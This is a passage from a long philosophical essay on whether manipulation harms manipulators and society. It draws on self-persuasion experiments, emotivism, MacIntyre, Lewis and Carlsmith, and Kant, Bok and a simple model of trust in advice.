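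The lucky contestants did better. For each extra percentage point of private confidence, employers rated a contestant's chances about 0.32 points higher. Roughly half of this increase came from the number the contestant named, and the rest apparently from their manner. The benefit of sincere confidence was small. The prospect of persuading someone raised confidence by 4 to 6 points, which would raise an employer's estimate by between one and two points.

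In some sessions, the employers first took a three-minute tutorial on spotting liars. These employers seemed to recognise the better performers and ignore confidence, which isn't what Trivers would predict. But very few contestants in those sessions happened to draw a misleading ball, so the result is hard to interpret.

In *Strategically delusional* (Soldà, Ke and colleagues, 2020), participants made their case in writing rather than face to face. They overestimated their scores more when they expected to persuade others, sought feedback in ways that tended to bring good news, and became more persuasive as their confidence rose. The effect on their beliefs was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation in a sample of 600. If self-deception mainly works by removing telltale signs from the face and voice, it makes sense that people would do less of it before writing. But the theory doesn't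 easily explain why there was any effect, since readers can't see or hear the writer.

### Debaters who draw a side

Most laboratory participants are amateurs at persuasion. To see whether experienced persuaders do the same thing, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international debating competitions (*Self-Persuasion*, 2021; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2022). The study covered 19 motions, on subjects such as free movement in the European Union and breaking up technology companies.

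Debating competitions are useful here because the organisers assign sides at random. If lawyers for tobacco companies doubt that smoking is very dangerous, their doubts may be why they took the job. A debater assigned to argue for geoengineering did not choose that side, and knows that it was assigned regardless of its merits.

The debaters had fifteen minutes to prepare. Just before they spoke, the researchers asked them how likely certain factual statements were to be true, and paid them for accuracy. For the debate about free movement, one statement was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in the Schengen Area. On average, debaters rated statements that helped their own side about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also about 6 points more confident that teams arguing their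 side in *other* rooms would win, so their confidence wasn't only in their own speaking.

When debaters could divide money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion, they showed no clear bias towards their own side before the debate but a slight one afterwards.

Listening to the other side for an hour did not correct this. Debaters could list more opposing arguments after the debate than before, but the gap on the facts was still about 5 points, and the gap in confidence was about 8. At the two online tournaments, Schwardmann and colleagues asked about the facts again the next day and found that about 80% of the post-debate gap remained. Making the reward for accuracy ten times larger had no clear effect either. The tendency is known among debaters, since the adjudicators predicted it fairly well.

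These effects are about a quarter of a standard deviation. Averaged with the charity result, they are only about 21% as large as those in earlier laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that the gap may exist because laboratories choose unusually divisive topics or because journals prefer striking results. Only one of the earlier studies has been replicated exactly, as far as they know. In that 1995 experiment, pairs of people negotiated a settlement in a made-up lawsuit, and they disagreed more about what was fair if they knew which side they were on before they read the evidence. A 2019 replication found the same pattern, but the effect was again smaller, at about half the original size.

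So the effect is probably real, and probably smaller than the early experiments suggested.

### Lying and talking to impress

None of this shows what happens to someone who knowingly lies. He may come to think worse of the people he lied to. Sagarin, Rhoads and Cialdini reported in 1998 that people who had lied to a partner without being caught judged the partner to be less honest, an effect they called "deceiver's distrust". The liar's false belief would be about the target, not the lie. He might turn down a good offer from an honest woman because he assumes she is lying too. But this is a single experiment, and a laboratory partner is a stranger. A husband who has lied to his wife for years has much other evidence about whether she is honest.

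Habitually misleading others may also be linked to gullibility. Littrell, Risko and Fugelsang (2021) studied bullshit, in roughly Frankfurt's sense, and distinguished *persuasive* bullshitting, which is meant to impress or win over others, from *evasive* bullshitting, which is meant to avoid a straight answer. Claiming that one's start-up will "transform the energy of human connection" is persuasive bullshitting, while calling a friend's terrible play "really something" is evasive.

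People who often talked to impress were more likely to be taken in by misleading material, such as grand-sounding but meaningless sentences. The link remained after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability and how analytically people think. Because the link was with talking to impress, it does not show that everyone who dodges a question is gullible.

The finding doesn't show that talking nonsense makes people worse at recognising it. Some people may find grand phrases impressive, and so both use them and fall for them. Or people who believe a lot of nonsense may go on to repeat it. In both cases the gullibility comes first, and a person could give up bullshitting and be just as easy to fool. To show that bullshitting makes people easier to fool, researchers would have to get a randomly chosen group to bullshit more for a few months and then test them, which nobody seems to have tried.

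### Honest advocates do it too

The better experiments are about persuasion, and most of what happens in them isn't manipulation. Debaters give arguments to adjudicators who know that the sides were assigned at random. Proponents of the indifference view would count these debaters as manipulators, but hardly anyone else would. A contestant who tells the employer his chances are 80% is lying if he privately puts them at 60%, but sincere if he has talked himself into believing 80%.

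If honest advocates persuade themselves as much as manipulators do, then the harm doesn't come from manipulation in particular. The thesis that manipulating people harms the manipulator could still be true, but it would lose most of its interest. A barrister, a charity fundraiser and a con man would all run the same risk, so the risk would not be a special reason to avoid being a con man.

Recent work casts further doubt on whether manipulators mislead themselves in order to persuade. Zhang and Rand (2024), in *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People*, planned an experiment that would pay one group to write messages persuading others to support or oppose a social issue, and a second group only to summarise the arguments for one side. On Trivers' theory, people should change their minds more when they have someone to persuade. If summarising changes their minds just as much,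 the wish to persuade isn't needed to explain the change, and a student writing a one-sided essay for homework would be affected too. The published paper's title, *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception* (2025), is its conclusion.

The debating study offers some support for this. Debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and this imbalance accounted for about 44% of their excess confidence in their side, but only 14% of the gap on factual beliefs. However, the contestants in Munich became more confident after merely hearing that they would have someone to persuade, before anyone had asked them to argue for anything. They may have begun rehearsing in their heads, which is hard to prevent in a laboratory.

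Deliberate manipulators might even be less likely to fool themselves. The swindler at the station knows that there is no concert, and practice will not persuade him otherwise. Self-persuasion needs evidence that is open to interpretation. Debating motions meet this condition because the organisers choose them to be balanced, and so does the question of how well one did on a test an hour ago. A manager who manipulates his staff into working weekends might easily come to believe that they enjoy it, but he is much less likely to believe that he pays them double.

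In *Othello*, Iago invents an affair between Desdemona and Cassio to stir up Roderigo. As soon as he is alone, he says that Cassio probably does love her, and that it is quite believable that she loves Cassio.

### How far this supports "typically"

In experiments, when people have a reason to persuade others and the facts leave some room for interpretation, their beliefs shift on average a few points towards what they want others to think. The shift can last at least until the next day. Because this is an average, many people may not shift at all. The experiments therefore support a weaker claim than the one a defender of the manipulator thesis wanted to make, which is that manipulation *typically* harms people who make a practice of it.

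The experiments also didn't follow anyone for longer than a weekend. Someone who tells the same story every day for ten years might drift much further than a debater who tells it once. The debating study gives a hint of this, since debates narrowed political disagreements, which the draw for sides hadn't reinforced, but not the disagreements between the two sides. But practice may also help, because more experienced debaters showed only about half as much bias about the facts as the others, although they were just as overconfident about their side's chances. Perhaps they had learned to discount their own arguments, or perhaps people who couldn't had given up debating.

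Evidence about salespeople outside the laboratory is suggestive. Schwardmann and colleagues mention research finding that financial advisers invest their own money in the same underperforming funds that earn them sales commissions. They also mention that before the crash of 2007–8, people who worked in sales at mortgage providers did worse with their own property than both other agents and people with no expertise. They say self-persuasion might explain these findings, but admit that this is speculative. It is equally possible that the advisers already preferred expensive funds before they began selling them.

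One experiment in their survey of the literature addresses that objection. Participants gave financial advice, and some received a commission for recommending a particular asset. Those advisers were about 17 percentage points more likely than the others to choose that asset for themselves. The experiment had only 99 participants, so the true difference could easily be much smaller. But giving bad advice for a commission is closer to real manipulation than debating is, and the bad advice apparently influenced the advisers too.

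### Whether a false belief that pays is still a harm

If Trivers is right, manipulators deceive themselves because it benefits them, so it may seem perverse to call that a harm. The overconfident contestant has a better chance of winning his €15. A two-year study of almost 1,000 Australian schoolboys, described in Scientific American, found that boys who overrated their own athletic ability became more popular. It didn't find that they became better athletes or happier. A boy who is popular partly because he overestimates his speed may not want anybody to correct him.

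A false belief that benefits its holder could still be bad for them in itself. Whether it is depends on one's theory of well-being, as with Tonya's mistake about the cousin. If the contestant cares about the money and not at all about his puzzle score, neither a hedonist nor a desire theorist has any reason to think the false belief is bad in itself.

But a false belief that is useful in one conversation can also affect what a person does outside it. In the online debates, adjudicators, who had no side to argue, answered the same factual questions as the debaters. Their answers gave them a 69.3% chance of winning the accuracy prize, compared with about 65.5% for the debaters. Schwardmann and colleagues calculate that self-persuasion cost a debater about €2 when the prize was €50. The adjudicators may have known more to begin with, so taking sides may not explain the whole difference. But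 if it explains even some of it, the debaters lost money without noticing or minding, and that is a loss whether or not knowledge is good in itself.

An adviser who believes in a bad fund may sell more of it, and his commissions may be worth more to him than the money he loses by investing in it himself. In that case, fooling himself leaves him better off overall. But his pension is still smaller than it would have been if he could have believed in the fund only at work, even if he never learns that other funds did better.

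This still falls short of the damage gaslighting does, since the adviser may be wrong about one fund and sensible about everything else. The debaters persuaded themselves of whichever side they drew in each round, but there is no sign that repeatedly doing this made them worse at telling what is true. The more experienced ones were, if anything, better at it. A manipulator who came to believe whatever he was selling would be much worse off, because he couldn't trust his own judgment even in everyday decisions such as buying a car. Nobody has yet shown that manipulating people has this effect. The station swindler never believed in the concert, and his judgment is presumably as good as it was before.

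## What becomes of manipulation if there are no objective values

The claim that manipulators are themselves manipulated can mean that impulses they have never examined control them. A swindler who never believes his own story, for example, may still not know why he wants what he is after. The writer C. S. Lewis famously argued that something like this is the fate of people who shape other people's values without believing in objective ones. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre concluded that without objective values, there would be no real difference between manipulating people and reasoning with them. If he is right, anyone who says that manipulation in particular is harmful has a serious problem.

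Suppose Irving tells Tonya that it would be wrong to break a promise to her sister. If breaking it really is wrong, he is pointing out a reason to keep it. But if he is only voicing his dislike in the hope that she will come to share it, his remark starts to look like manipulation, much like his sulking.

### Moral judgements as attitudes

Emotivism is the view that moral judgements express the speaker's attitudes and are used to shift other people's. Mahon (2013), in *MacIntyre and the Emotivists*, traces it to Cambridge in the 1920s, where C. K. Ogden and I. A. Richards suggested that "good", in its moral use, refers to nothing and only expresses or arouses feeling. C. D. Broad later illustrated the idea by translating "That is good" as "That's an act of self-sacrifice. Hurrah!"

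A. J. Ayer gave the first full statement of emotivism in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). He held that a statement can be true or false only if it is true by definition or if observation can test it, and he thought that "Stealing money is wrong" was neither. He compared it to writing "Stealing money!!", with exclamation marks whose shape shows a special kind of disapproval. In Ayer's view, the speaker is venting his disapproval, much as someone vents pain by saying "ouch", rather than reporting it, because a report could be false.

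Ayer rejected definitions of "wrong" that would let observation test moral claims, such as "causing less happiness than the alternatives". He adapted an argument from G. E. Moore. People can say without contradicting themselves that it is sometimes wrong to do what would cause the most happiness, so this definition can't be right. Moore had concluded that goodness is a property that science can't study. The emotivists kept his argument but denied that there was any such property.

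Charles Stevenson paid more attention to influence, proposing in a 1937 article that "This is good" means something like "I do like this; do so as well". He imagined two men arguing about whether the state should give money to the unemployed. They agree about all the consequences, but one is sympathetic by nature and the other is cold. Stevenson thought no rational method could settle their disagreement. The sympathetic man might still win the cold one over by describing the sufferings of the poor so movingly that he comes to see life differently.

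The sympathetic man isn't using force, and if Stevenson is right, he isn't exactly reasoning either. That seems to put him between persuasion and coercion, where philosophers usually place manipulation.

### MacIntyre's argument

In *After Virtue* (1981), as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre* explains, MacIntyre held that if emotivism is true, no "genuine distinction between manipulative and non-manipulative social relations" survives. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

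1. To reason with someone about what she ought to do, you have to appeal to a standard that doesn't depend on what either of you happens to want.
2. If emotivism is true, there are no such standards, and moral judgements can only express one person's preferences and work on another's.
3. So anyone who makes a moral judgement to someone who disagrees is trying to bring her feelings into line with his own, by whatever means will do it.
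4. That is how manipulators treat people.

MacIntyre doesn't accept emotivism himself. He thinks we can rationally work out what the best life for humans is. He also objects that emotivists can't say which feelings moral judgements express, except by calling them feelings of moral approval, which is circular. And he thinks they confuse what a sentence means with what someone uses it to do. An angry schoolmaster can vent his feelings by shouting "Seven times seven equals forty-nine!" at a boy who has got his sums wrong, but the sentence is still about numbers.

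However, MacIntyre believes that most people in modern societies act as if emotivism were true. In his view, everyone then treats everyone else as a means, and even someone who doesn't want to live this way has to seek power over others to stop them from manipulating him.

The weak point in the argument is the phrase "by whatever means will do it". Stevenson's sympathetic man could describe real poverty to his opponent, or he could hire actors to pose as starving neighbours. Either way he is trying to change his opponent's feelings, but only the actors would give the opponent false beliefs. Emotivism is a theory about value judgements, so an emotivist can still say it is false that the actors are starving, just as it is false that Desdemona was unfaithful. Stevenson also remarked that neither side need domineer in such a disagreement, because each may be willing to listen to the other.

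The economist John Maynard Keynes recalled how Moore's admirers argued about what was good. They thought they were detecting an objective property, but the winner was usually whoever sounded most certain. Moore would gasp with incredulity, Lytton Strachey would fall grimly silent, and Lowes Dickinson would shrug. MacIntyre uses this anecdote against emotivism's forerunners and takes it to show that they were really expressing preferences. But it also counts against him, because it shows that people who believe in an objective standard can still bully each other in this way.

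Another of MacIntyre's points supports a better argument. "That is bad!" sounds like an appeal to an impersonal standard, but "I disapprove of this; do so as well!" does not. If there is no such standard, the speaker claims an authority he doesn't have. Stevenson himself observed that a moral sentence, unlike a command, can change people "in a much more subtle, less fully conscious way", which is close to the definition of manipulation as hidden influence.

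The false authority of moral language is a real difficulty for an emotivist who tells people what is right and wrong without disclosing his theory. But he could explain what he means by moral words, or speak to people who already understand them that way. They wouldn't be misled, just as a suit doesn't mislead interviewers who know how little it shows about a candidate. MacIntyre concludes that if emotivism is true, people should presumably give up traditional moral language. That would remove the false authority, and people could still try to change one another's attitudes.

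Bruce Waller defended emotivism against MacIntyre in 1986. According to Paz's *Alasdair MacIntyre e o emotivismo moral* (2022), Waller thought MacIntyre's objections applied only to early versions of the theory. He preferred Rudolf Carnap and Herbert Feigl's later version, which holds that reasoning can't settle disagreements about basic values but can settle more particular questions among people who share those values. Waller thought most moral judgements concern these particular questions. If Irving and Tonya both care about keeping their word, for example, he can reason with her about whether she really made her sister a promise and whether her sister has since released her from it. Waller added that trying to persuade someone through her emotions is not necessarily manipulative. That seems right, since a picture of a diseased lung can frighten a smoker without manipulating her.

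Waller's reply covers much of ordinary life but not Stevenson's example, in which the two men don't share the relevant values. In *The Problems with Emotivism*, John Lemos (2000) answered the recent defences of emotivism and sided with MacIntyre. He says MacIntyre's criticisms may also apply to existentialism and other subjectivist views. But Allan (2015), in *A Defence of Emotivism*, argues that Stevenson's critics have mostly read him too hastily.

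### The manager

In MacIntyre's view, the manager puts emotivism into practice. The manager doesn't ask whether his organisation's aims are worth pursuing. He bases his authority on a claim to know how to direct people towards those aims effectively, a kind of claim the sociologist Max Weber had described.

MacIntyre thinks this expertise is an illusion. To have it, managers would need generalisations about human behaviour as dependable as the laws of natural science, and people are too unpredictable for any to exist. If he is right, managers are mistaken about themselves as well as manipulative. A manager might take credit for a good year that he did nothing to bring about, and then confidently reorganise a department that was working well.

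But people can manipulate others without knowing any laws of human behavior. The surgeon who mentions survivors and not deaths only needs to know that more patients tend to agree when she does. A manager may have no idea how to make a whole firm more productive and still be very good at making one employee feel guilty for leaving at five. MacIntyre can't deny this without undermining his own criticism, because if managers had no influence over anyone, there would be little manipulation to criticize.

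Sinnicks (2016), in *Leadership After Virtue*, thinks that MacIntyre's picture of management is outdated at best, and that managers don't aim to be neutral about values. But he thinks the central charge still holds, because charismatic leadership, which became more fashionable after MacIntyre wrote, seems to embody emotivism even more than bureaucracy does. A charismatic leader has to influence his staff's values because he wants them to care about what he cares about, whereas a bureaucrat may be satisfied if they follow the rules.

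### Lewis and the Conditioners

Lewis was worried about people who could do this to everyone. *The Abolition of Man* (1943) begins with a school textbook whose authors tell pupils that a man who calls a waterfall sublime is only talking about his own feelings. Lewis believed that some things really do deserve admiration or contempt, and that civilisations everywhere have recognised a single moral law, which he called the *Tao*, from the Chinese word for "the Way". His argument about what happens to people who reject it can be set out in steps:

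1. Teachers who think that they and their pupils answer to the same standard initiate their pupils into it, as old birds teach young birds to fly.
2. Teachers who recognise no such standard can only produce values in their pupils, as a poultry-keeper makes birds "thus or thus" for purposes the birds know nothing about.
3. Science may one day give a small group of people, the Conditioners, the power to decide what all later generations will value.
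4. The Conditioners will decide what everyone's conscience says, and whether people go on believing in duty at all. So they can't look to conscience or duty for guidance.
5. Without a standard, they can choose only by the strength of their own impulses.
6. Those impulses come from nature. So nature controls the Conditioners, and through them it controls everyone else.

Lewis illustrates the difference between initiating and conditioning with a Roman father who tells his son that it is sweet and seemly to die for one's country. If the father believes this, he is initiating his son by handing on what he takes to be the truth. If he doesn't believe it but finds it useful for his son to believe it, he is conditioning him.

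Smilde, in *C. S. Lewis*, explains why having no standard leads to following impulse. Every human motive has become something for the Conditioners to choose, so no motive is left to guide their choice. Unless they stop acting altogether, they will act on whatever happens to move them. Lewis expected this to be mainly the desire for pleasure. Nobody ever claimed that this desire was objectively correct, so nobody can talk the Conditioners out of it by showing that it isn't. Goggans, a philosopher sympathetic to Lewis, says that their attempt to gain ultimate freedom makes them slaves to their animal natures.

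Irving might be in a position similar to that of the Conditioners, on a small scale. He tells Tonya that a good friend wouldn't do Y, though he neither believes in any such rule nor follows it. He wants her to do X, and if someone asked him why, he might only be able to answer that he wants her to.

### Whether nature controls the Conditioners

In an essay about whether it is tyrannical to shape the values of future people and AI systems, Joe Carlsmith agrees with Lewis that if there is a true moral law, it is extremely important not to lose sight of it. But Lewis also says that without "a dogmatic belief in objective value," all rule is tyranny. Carlsmith calls this a scare tactic. Even if the absence of objective values had terrible consequences, that would be no evidence that they exist. And if the belief is false, holding it dogmatically won't free anyone and will make the tyrants harder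 to correct, because they will think their rule is legitimate.

This is a good objection to using the Conditioners as an argument for the *Tao*. But even if Lewis is wrong about the *Tao*, he could be right about what happens to people who manipulate others without it, so the individual steps of his argument still matter.

The step to impulse depends on an ambiguity in the word "natural". If human beings are part of nature, then all their motives are natural, including love of justice. Lewis's conclusion is alarming only if "natural" impulses are things like greed and lust, and he gives no good reason to think these are all the Conditioners would have left. Carlsmith points out that people who think values are part of nature can be vegetarians, tree-huggers and art critics. If they could make themselves love cruelty instead of joy, they could decide against it because they love joy and don't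 want a crueller world.

Lewis would object that their love of joy is then judging itself. He wrote of duty, "Duty itself is up for trial: it cannot also be the judge." Carlsmith replies that someone can hold a value now even if they are able to change it. Someone who could redefine the word "dog" to mean cats can still talk sensibly about dogs today. Similarly, a parliament that can repeal any law still has to obey the laws it hasn't repealed.

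Even if the Conditioners' motives all have natural causes, it doesn't follow that nature has enslaved them. Carlsmith imagines that he can create either Alice, who wants only to make paperclips, or Bob, who loves joy. Whoever he creates will get a machine that can produce paperclips or joy. He creates Bob because he knows Bob will use it to produce joy. Carlsmith argues that Bob is as free as anyone, because Bob can think for as long as he likes, nobody is threatening him, and his brain might have been exactly the same if he had come into existence by chance. This is a version of compatibilism, the view that a choice can be free even though something caused it.

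Many philosophers reject compatibilism. But if causes do take away freedom, they take it away from everyone, including honest teachers and people who never try to influence anybody, so manipulators would be no worse off than anyone else.

It is also hard to see how nature could literally manipulate the Conditioners, since it has no intentions. Even on the account that doesn't require intentions, an influence is manipulative only if it exists partly because it bypasses people's rational decisions. Panic might meet that condition, since ancestors who stopped to think about an approaching lion perhaps left fewer descendants than those who panicked. But panic would then manipulate nearly everyone, often to their benefit.

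Lewis's account of the Conditioners' victims has a different weakness, which rests on Carlsmith's distinction between shaping who will exist and altering someone who already does. If he creates Bob instead of Alice, he goes against nobody's wishes, and Bob is glad to be alive. If he breaks into Alice's house while she sleeps and changes her brain so that she loves joy, he does something to her that she would hate. As the philosopher Derek Parfit showed, what we do to influence distant generations nearly always affects which people will exist.

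Carlsmith doesn't think this makes everything permissible. His counterexample is a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. The distinction doesn't help ordinary manipulators. Irving isn't deciding what sort of person to create, because Tonya already exists and wants to do Y.

The most serious problem for the claim that manipulators harm themselves is that Lewis's Conditioners lose control of themselves by rejecting objective values, not by manipulating people. A hermit who rejected the same values would be just as much at the mercy of his impulses, though he had never influenced anyone. Lewis's argument also wouldn't apply to a priest who believed firmly in the *Tao* and faked a miracle to fill his church, because he would have a standard to guide him.

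Lewis does suggest a link when he writes that "if man chooses to treat himself as raw material, raw material he will be". Taken literally, this is hard to believe, because, as Carlsmith notes, objectively real things usually stay where they are when people close their eyes. A tree doesn't stop being beautiful because a logger sees it only as beams. But the logger may cut it down, and a man who gets used to treating other people's convictions as tools for influencing them might similarly become careless with his own.

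Manipulation could also protect the manipulator's impulses from examination. When Irving argues with Tonya, he has to say why she should do what he wants, and she may point out that his reasons are bad. He can avoid this by sulking. In *Othello*, Iago mentions a rumour that Othello has slept with Iago's wife. He says he doesn't know if it is true but will act as if he were certain. If he had accused Othello openly, he would have had to hear Othello's answer.

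This seems to me a likelier route from manipulation to unexamined impulse than the one Lewis describes, but it isn't inevitable.

A manipulator can question his own motives or discuss them with a friend, and Irving first tried reasoning with Tonya. An unexamined impulse is also not always bad for the person who has it. For example, a man who has never asked himself why he is so fond of his children is no worse off for that.

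### Drawing the line by procedure

Carlsmith concedes that Lewis has found a real difficulty for anti-realists, who deny that there are objective values. They have no obvious account of how moral argument differs from conditioning. They could try to show people only what follows from the values those people already hold, for example by helping Alice, who values paperclips, to make more of them. But an anti-realist who wants Alice to care about happiness instead will struggle to explain why convincing her isn't just another way of altering her to suit himself.

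The difficulty is greater with children. A mother who teaches her small daughter to share can't first check whether the girl's true values are those of Ayn Rand, the novelist who praised selfishness. The girl probably has no settled values yet, so her mother has to help shape who she becomes. Carlsmith thinks that adults remain partly unformed too, and that friends, lovers and artists keep shaping one another's values.

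Moral realists can't distinguish good moral argument from conditioning just by saying that it leads people to the truth. Even if there were true values, someone could pin people down and alter their brains until they held those values. Carlsmith remarks that Christians need not endorse inquisitions. Realists therefore also need to distinguish acceptable ways of spreading the truth from unacceptable ones, and anti-realists may be able to use the same distinction.

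Carlsmith suggests that it matters whether people consent to an influence, understand what they are getting into, and are free to leave. He also cares about the method, and is happy for others to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but not by adjusting his neurons. He doesn't treat this as an absolute rule. He thinks it would be permissible to fire a dart that made a Nazi permanently kind if that were the only way to stop him from killing five children. Firing it at a law-abiding woman who stacks paperclips in her garden would be very different.

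A simpler procedure would be to offer people only reasons one accepts oneself. This rule fits Claudia Mills's view that manipulators knowingly pass off bad reasons as good ones. Whether a speaker accepts a reason is a fact about the speaker, so the rule doesn't require any reason to be objectively good. It even gives the right answer about Lewis's two Roman fathers, who differ in whether they believe what they teach, not in whether it is true. An emotivist who really admires soldiers who die for their country can teach his son to admire them without pretence.

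The rule is slightly too strict. An atheist might remind a Christian friend that her faith requires her to forgive her brother. He doesn't accept that reason himself, but she knows he doesn't, and he isn't manipulating her. A better rule would forbid pretending to accept reasons that one rejects.

The rule is also too lenient, as the case of a sincere propagandist shows. Suppose a man who runs a wartime radio station believes every word he broadcasts about the justice of the war and accepts all the reasons he gives. But he repeats the same slogans every ten minutes because tired listeners stop questioning them, he never mentions the casualties, and he jams the foreign stations. He seems to be manipulating his listeners even though he is sincere.

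To deal with the broadcaster, the procedure has to cover methods as well as reasons. It could require him to leave his listeners able to check what he tells them and to answer back, which rules out the jamming. Or it could adapt Dowding and Oprea's hypothetical disclosure test and consider how listeners would have reacted, before the broadcasts began, if they had known exactly what he would do and why. Their later reactions would be unsuitable because by the end of the war they might be grateful for the jamming. This test won't work for children who have grown up with the station, since they had no earlier view of the war for him to override. The first requirement works better for them, at least once they are old enough to tune in to other stations.

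None of these requirements depends on moral realism, but they assume that some reasons for belief are better than others. Someone who thought evidence was also only a matter of attitude couldn't explain what the listeners lose when they can't check the news. Lewis feared that people who explained away value would end up explaining away reason too. Emotivists needn't go that far, and Ayer, for example, thought statements about casualties could be true or false.

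Anti-realists still have to say why anyone should care about these procedures. They can reply that most people do care, because they hate finding out that someone has kept the facts from them. That won't persuade a propagandist who doesn't care. An anti-realist could ask him how he would feel if the enemy jammed his station, but if he wouldn't mind, she may have no further argument. A realist could tell him that jamming is objectively wrong, but the propagandist could still keep doing it.

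## Whether manipulation wears away social trust

According to the trust thesis, manipulation harms third parties by wearing away social trust. The propagandist who jams foreign stations, for example, may also harm people who never listened to him. Suppose his listeners learn after the war about the casualties he never mentioned. The next time an honest radio station correctly warns of a flood, some of them stay at home, and so do neighbours who follow their example.

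People who worry that manipulation wears away social trust often say that it damages the "social fabric". The phrase can refer to social trust itself, which is an attitude. It can also refer to the reliability of testimony, meaning how often what people tell one another is true and sincere. Or it can refer to practices such as promising and advising, which work only if people know roughly what to expect from one another.

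Trust, trustworthiness and the practices that rely on them can each change without the others. If a false rumour convinces a village that its honest doctor takes bribes from a drug company, trust in him falls although his advice is as good as ever. If he really starts taking bribes and nobody finds out, his advice gets worse but trust in him stays the same. Practices can also survive a good deal of dishonesty. Some tenants break their promises, so landlords ask for deposits, and people go on renting flats.

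### A wrong to mankind

In 1797 the French philosopher Benjamin Constant criticised an unnamed German philosopher for claiming that it is a crime to lie even to a murderer who is chasing your friend and asks whether your friend is hiding in your house. Constant thought that an unconditional duty to tell the truth "would make all society impossible". He held that we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that injures others.

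Kant (1797), in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*, defended the claim. His main argument goes roughly as follows:

1. When you can't avoid answering, you owe truthfulness to everyone, not just to the person who is asking.
2. A liar does what he can to make people stop believing declarations in general.
3. Contracts depend on declarations, so he also does what he can to deprive contractual rights of their force.
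4. So a lie always wrongs mankind, even if it wrongs nobody in particular.

Kant admits that the lie does no wrong to the murderer, who has no right to force an answer. But he thinks the lie still "vitiates the source of justice".

Kant's second step is a claim about wrongdoing. As a prediction it would be plainly false, since people will go on signing leases even if you lie to a murderer on your doorstep. Kant distinguishes harming someone from wronging them, and says that if you tell the murderer the truth and your friend dies, you have harmed your friend only by accident. The liar does wrong "formally, though not materially", because he treats truthfulness as a rule with exceptions. Kant considers this much worse than an injustice to an individual. Even if he is right, he has shown only that the liar wrongs everyone, while the trust thesis claims that manipulation leaves people worse off.

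In the *Doctrine of Right*, also from 1797, Kant treats lies as legally permissible if they don't deprive anyone of rights or property. Mahon (2012) argues in *Kant on Lying as a Crime against Humanity* that this is consistent with Kant's condemnation of lying to the murderer. Whether or not the two are consistent, Kant doesn't base the wrongness of that lie on how much damage it does.

Kant also considers the consequences of lying. Suppose you tell the murderer that your friend has gone out, and your friend has in fact slipped out without your knowing. The murderer turns back, meets him in the street and kills him. Kant thinks the law could then hold you responsible, whereas if you had told the truth, the neighbours might have caught the murderer while he was searching the house. This is possible, but most people hiding in a house would prefer that you lie.

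Kant's argument also leaves out a lot of manipulation that involves no lies. Irving declares nothing when he sulks, and the woman who mentions her new roof but not her flooded cellar says only true things.

### Trust as a shared good

The philosopher Sissela Bok made a more practical case in her 1978 book *Lying*. In Fullinwider's paraphrase (2007, *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*), she asks us to imagine a world where people don't generally tell the truth. You would have to find out everything for yourself, and you probably couldn't, because you would have learned nothing from textbooks you had no reason to believe. So everyone benefits enormously from the practice of truth-telling. A liar is a free rider, because she depends on this practice to be believed but leaves other people to keep it going. Unless she can explain why she is special, fairness requires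 her to do her part.

Imagining a world without trust shows how much we would lose if all trust disappeared, but not how much we lose when one person lies. A world without water would be unbearable, but it doesn't matter if someone spills a glass. Free riding can also be unfair without being harmful. A man who travels without a ticket on a half-empty train treats the other passengers unfairly, but he doesn't slow them down or take anyone's seat.

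In *Can Lawyers Be Trusted?* (1990), Bok compares trust to the atmosphere, which many unrelated activities pollute a little at a time until the damage is serious. She also cites the economist Partha Dasgupta, who thinks trust is fragile because trust in one institution supports trust in others. If people trust the government less, for example, it becomes less able to safeguard their agreements with one another. A tenant who thinks the courts are corrupt has less reason to rely on her lease, even if her landlord is honest.

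Bok's own example complicates the comparison. A 1984 revision of American lawyers' professional rules required them to keep quiet about crimes their clients were planning unless a crime was likely to cause imminent death or substantial bodily harm, and even then they could choose whether to speak up. Lawyers defend confidentiality as the way to deserve their clients' trust, but it gives investors whom a client is about to defraud good reason to trust lawyers less. The same rule can therefore increase clients' trust in lawyers while reducing other people's. And a lawyer who keeps a secret as the rules openly require isn't manipulating anybody, so people can lose trust without manipulation.

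Trust may also differ from air in that it depends on use. Bok cites another economist, Albert Hirschman, who argued that trust may grow when people use it and wither when they don't. If so, a swindler may do more damage than he seems to, because a woman who stops dealing with strangers after he cheats her never finds out how many of the others were honest.

### Manipulation needs honest speech

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that manipulative speech works only because people usually speak to reach understanding. A swindler at a station can sell a tourist a fake concert ticket because people who buy concert tickets usually get to hear a concert. If most ticket sellers were swindlers, the tourist would walk past.

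This argument covers more cases than Kant's, since manipulators who don't lie also rely on other people's sincerity. Irving's sulking works on Tonya because people who sulk are usually hurt. If she decided that he could start and stop at will, she would probably find his sulking much easier to ignore.

Manipulation can depend on honest speech without damaging it. Manipulators have an interest in keeping manipulation rare, because they need people to believe them. But no single manipulator can do much to keep it rare, and each gains by manipulating.

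### A model of advice

A simple model shows how many manipulators it takes to spoil things. Suppose Tonya moves to a city with 100 people who give advice. She meets one at random and can't tell whether that adviser is honest. If she follows honest advice she gains 3 points, if she follows manipulative advice she loses 5, and if she ignores the advice nothing changes. The numbers are invented. If h is the share of advisers who are honest, then following advice gives her on average

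3h − 5(1 − h) = 8h − 5.

This is at least zero when h is at least 5/8, or 62.5%. With 20 manipulators, she can expect to gain 1.4 points each time she takes advice. If one more adviser starts manipulating, that falls by 0.08, to 1.32.

| Manipulators among 100 advisers | Average result of following advice | Best she can do if she knows the number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 20 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
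| 21 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 37 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 38 | −0.04 | 0, by ignoring everyone |
| 50 | −1.00 | 0, by ignoring everyone |

When there are 38 manipulators, Tonya stops listening. The 62 honest advisers lose their influence over her, and so do the manipulators.

The loss of 0.08 is the same harm the manipulator does to his targets, so a defender of the trust thesis who added it as separate damage to society would be counting it twice. Meeting the new manipulator leaves someone 8 points worse off than if he had stayed honest. Tonya has a 1 in 100 chance of meeting him, so the 0.08 is her share of that risk.

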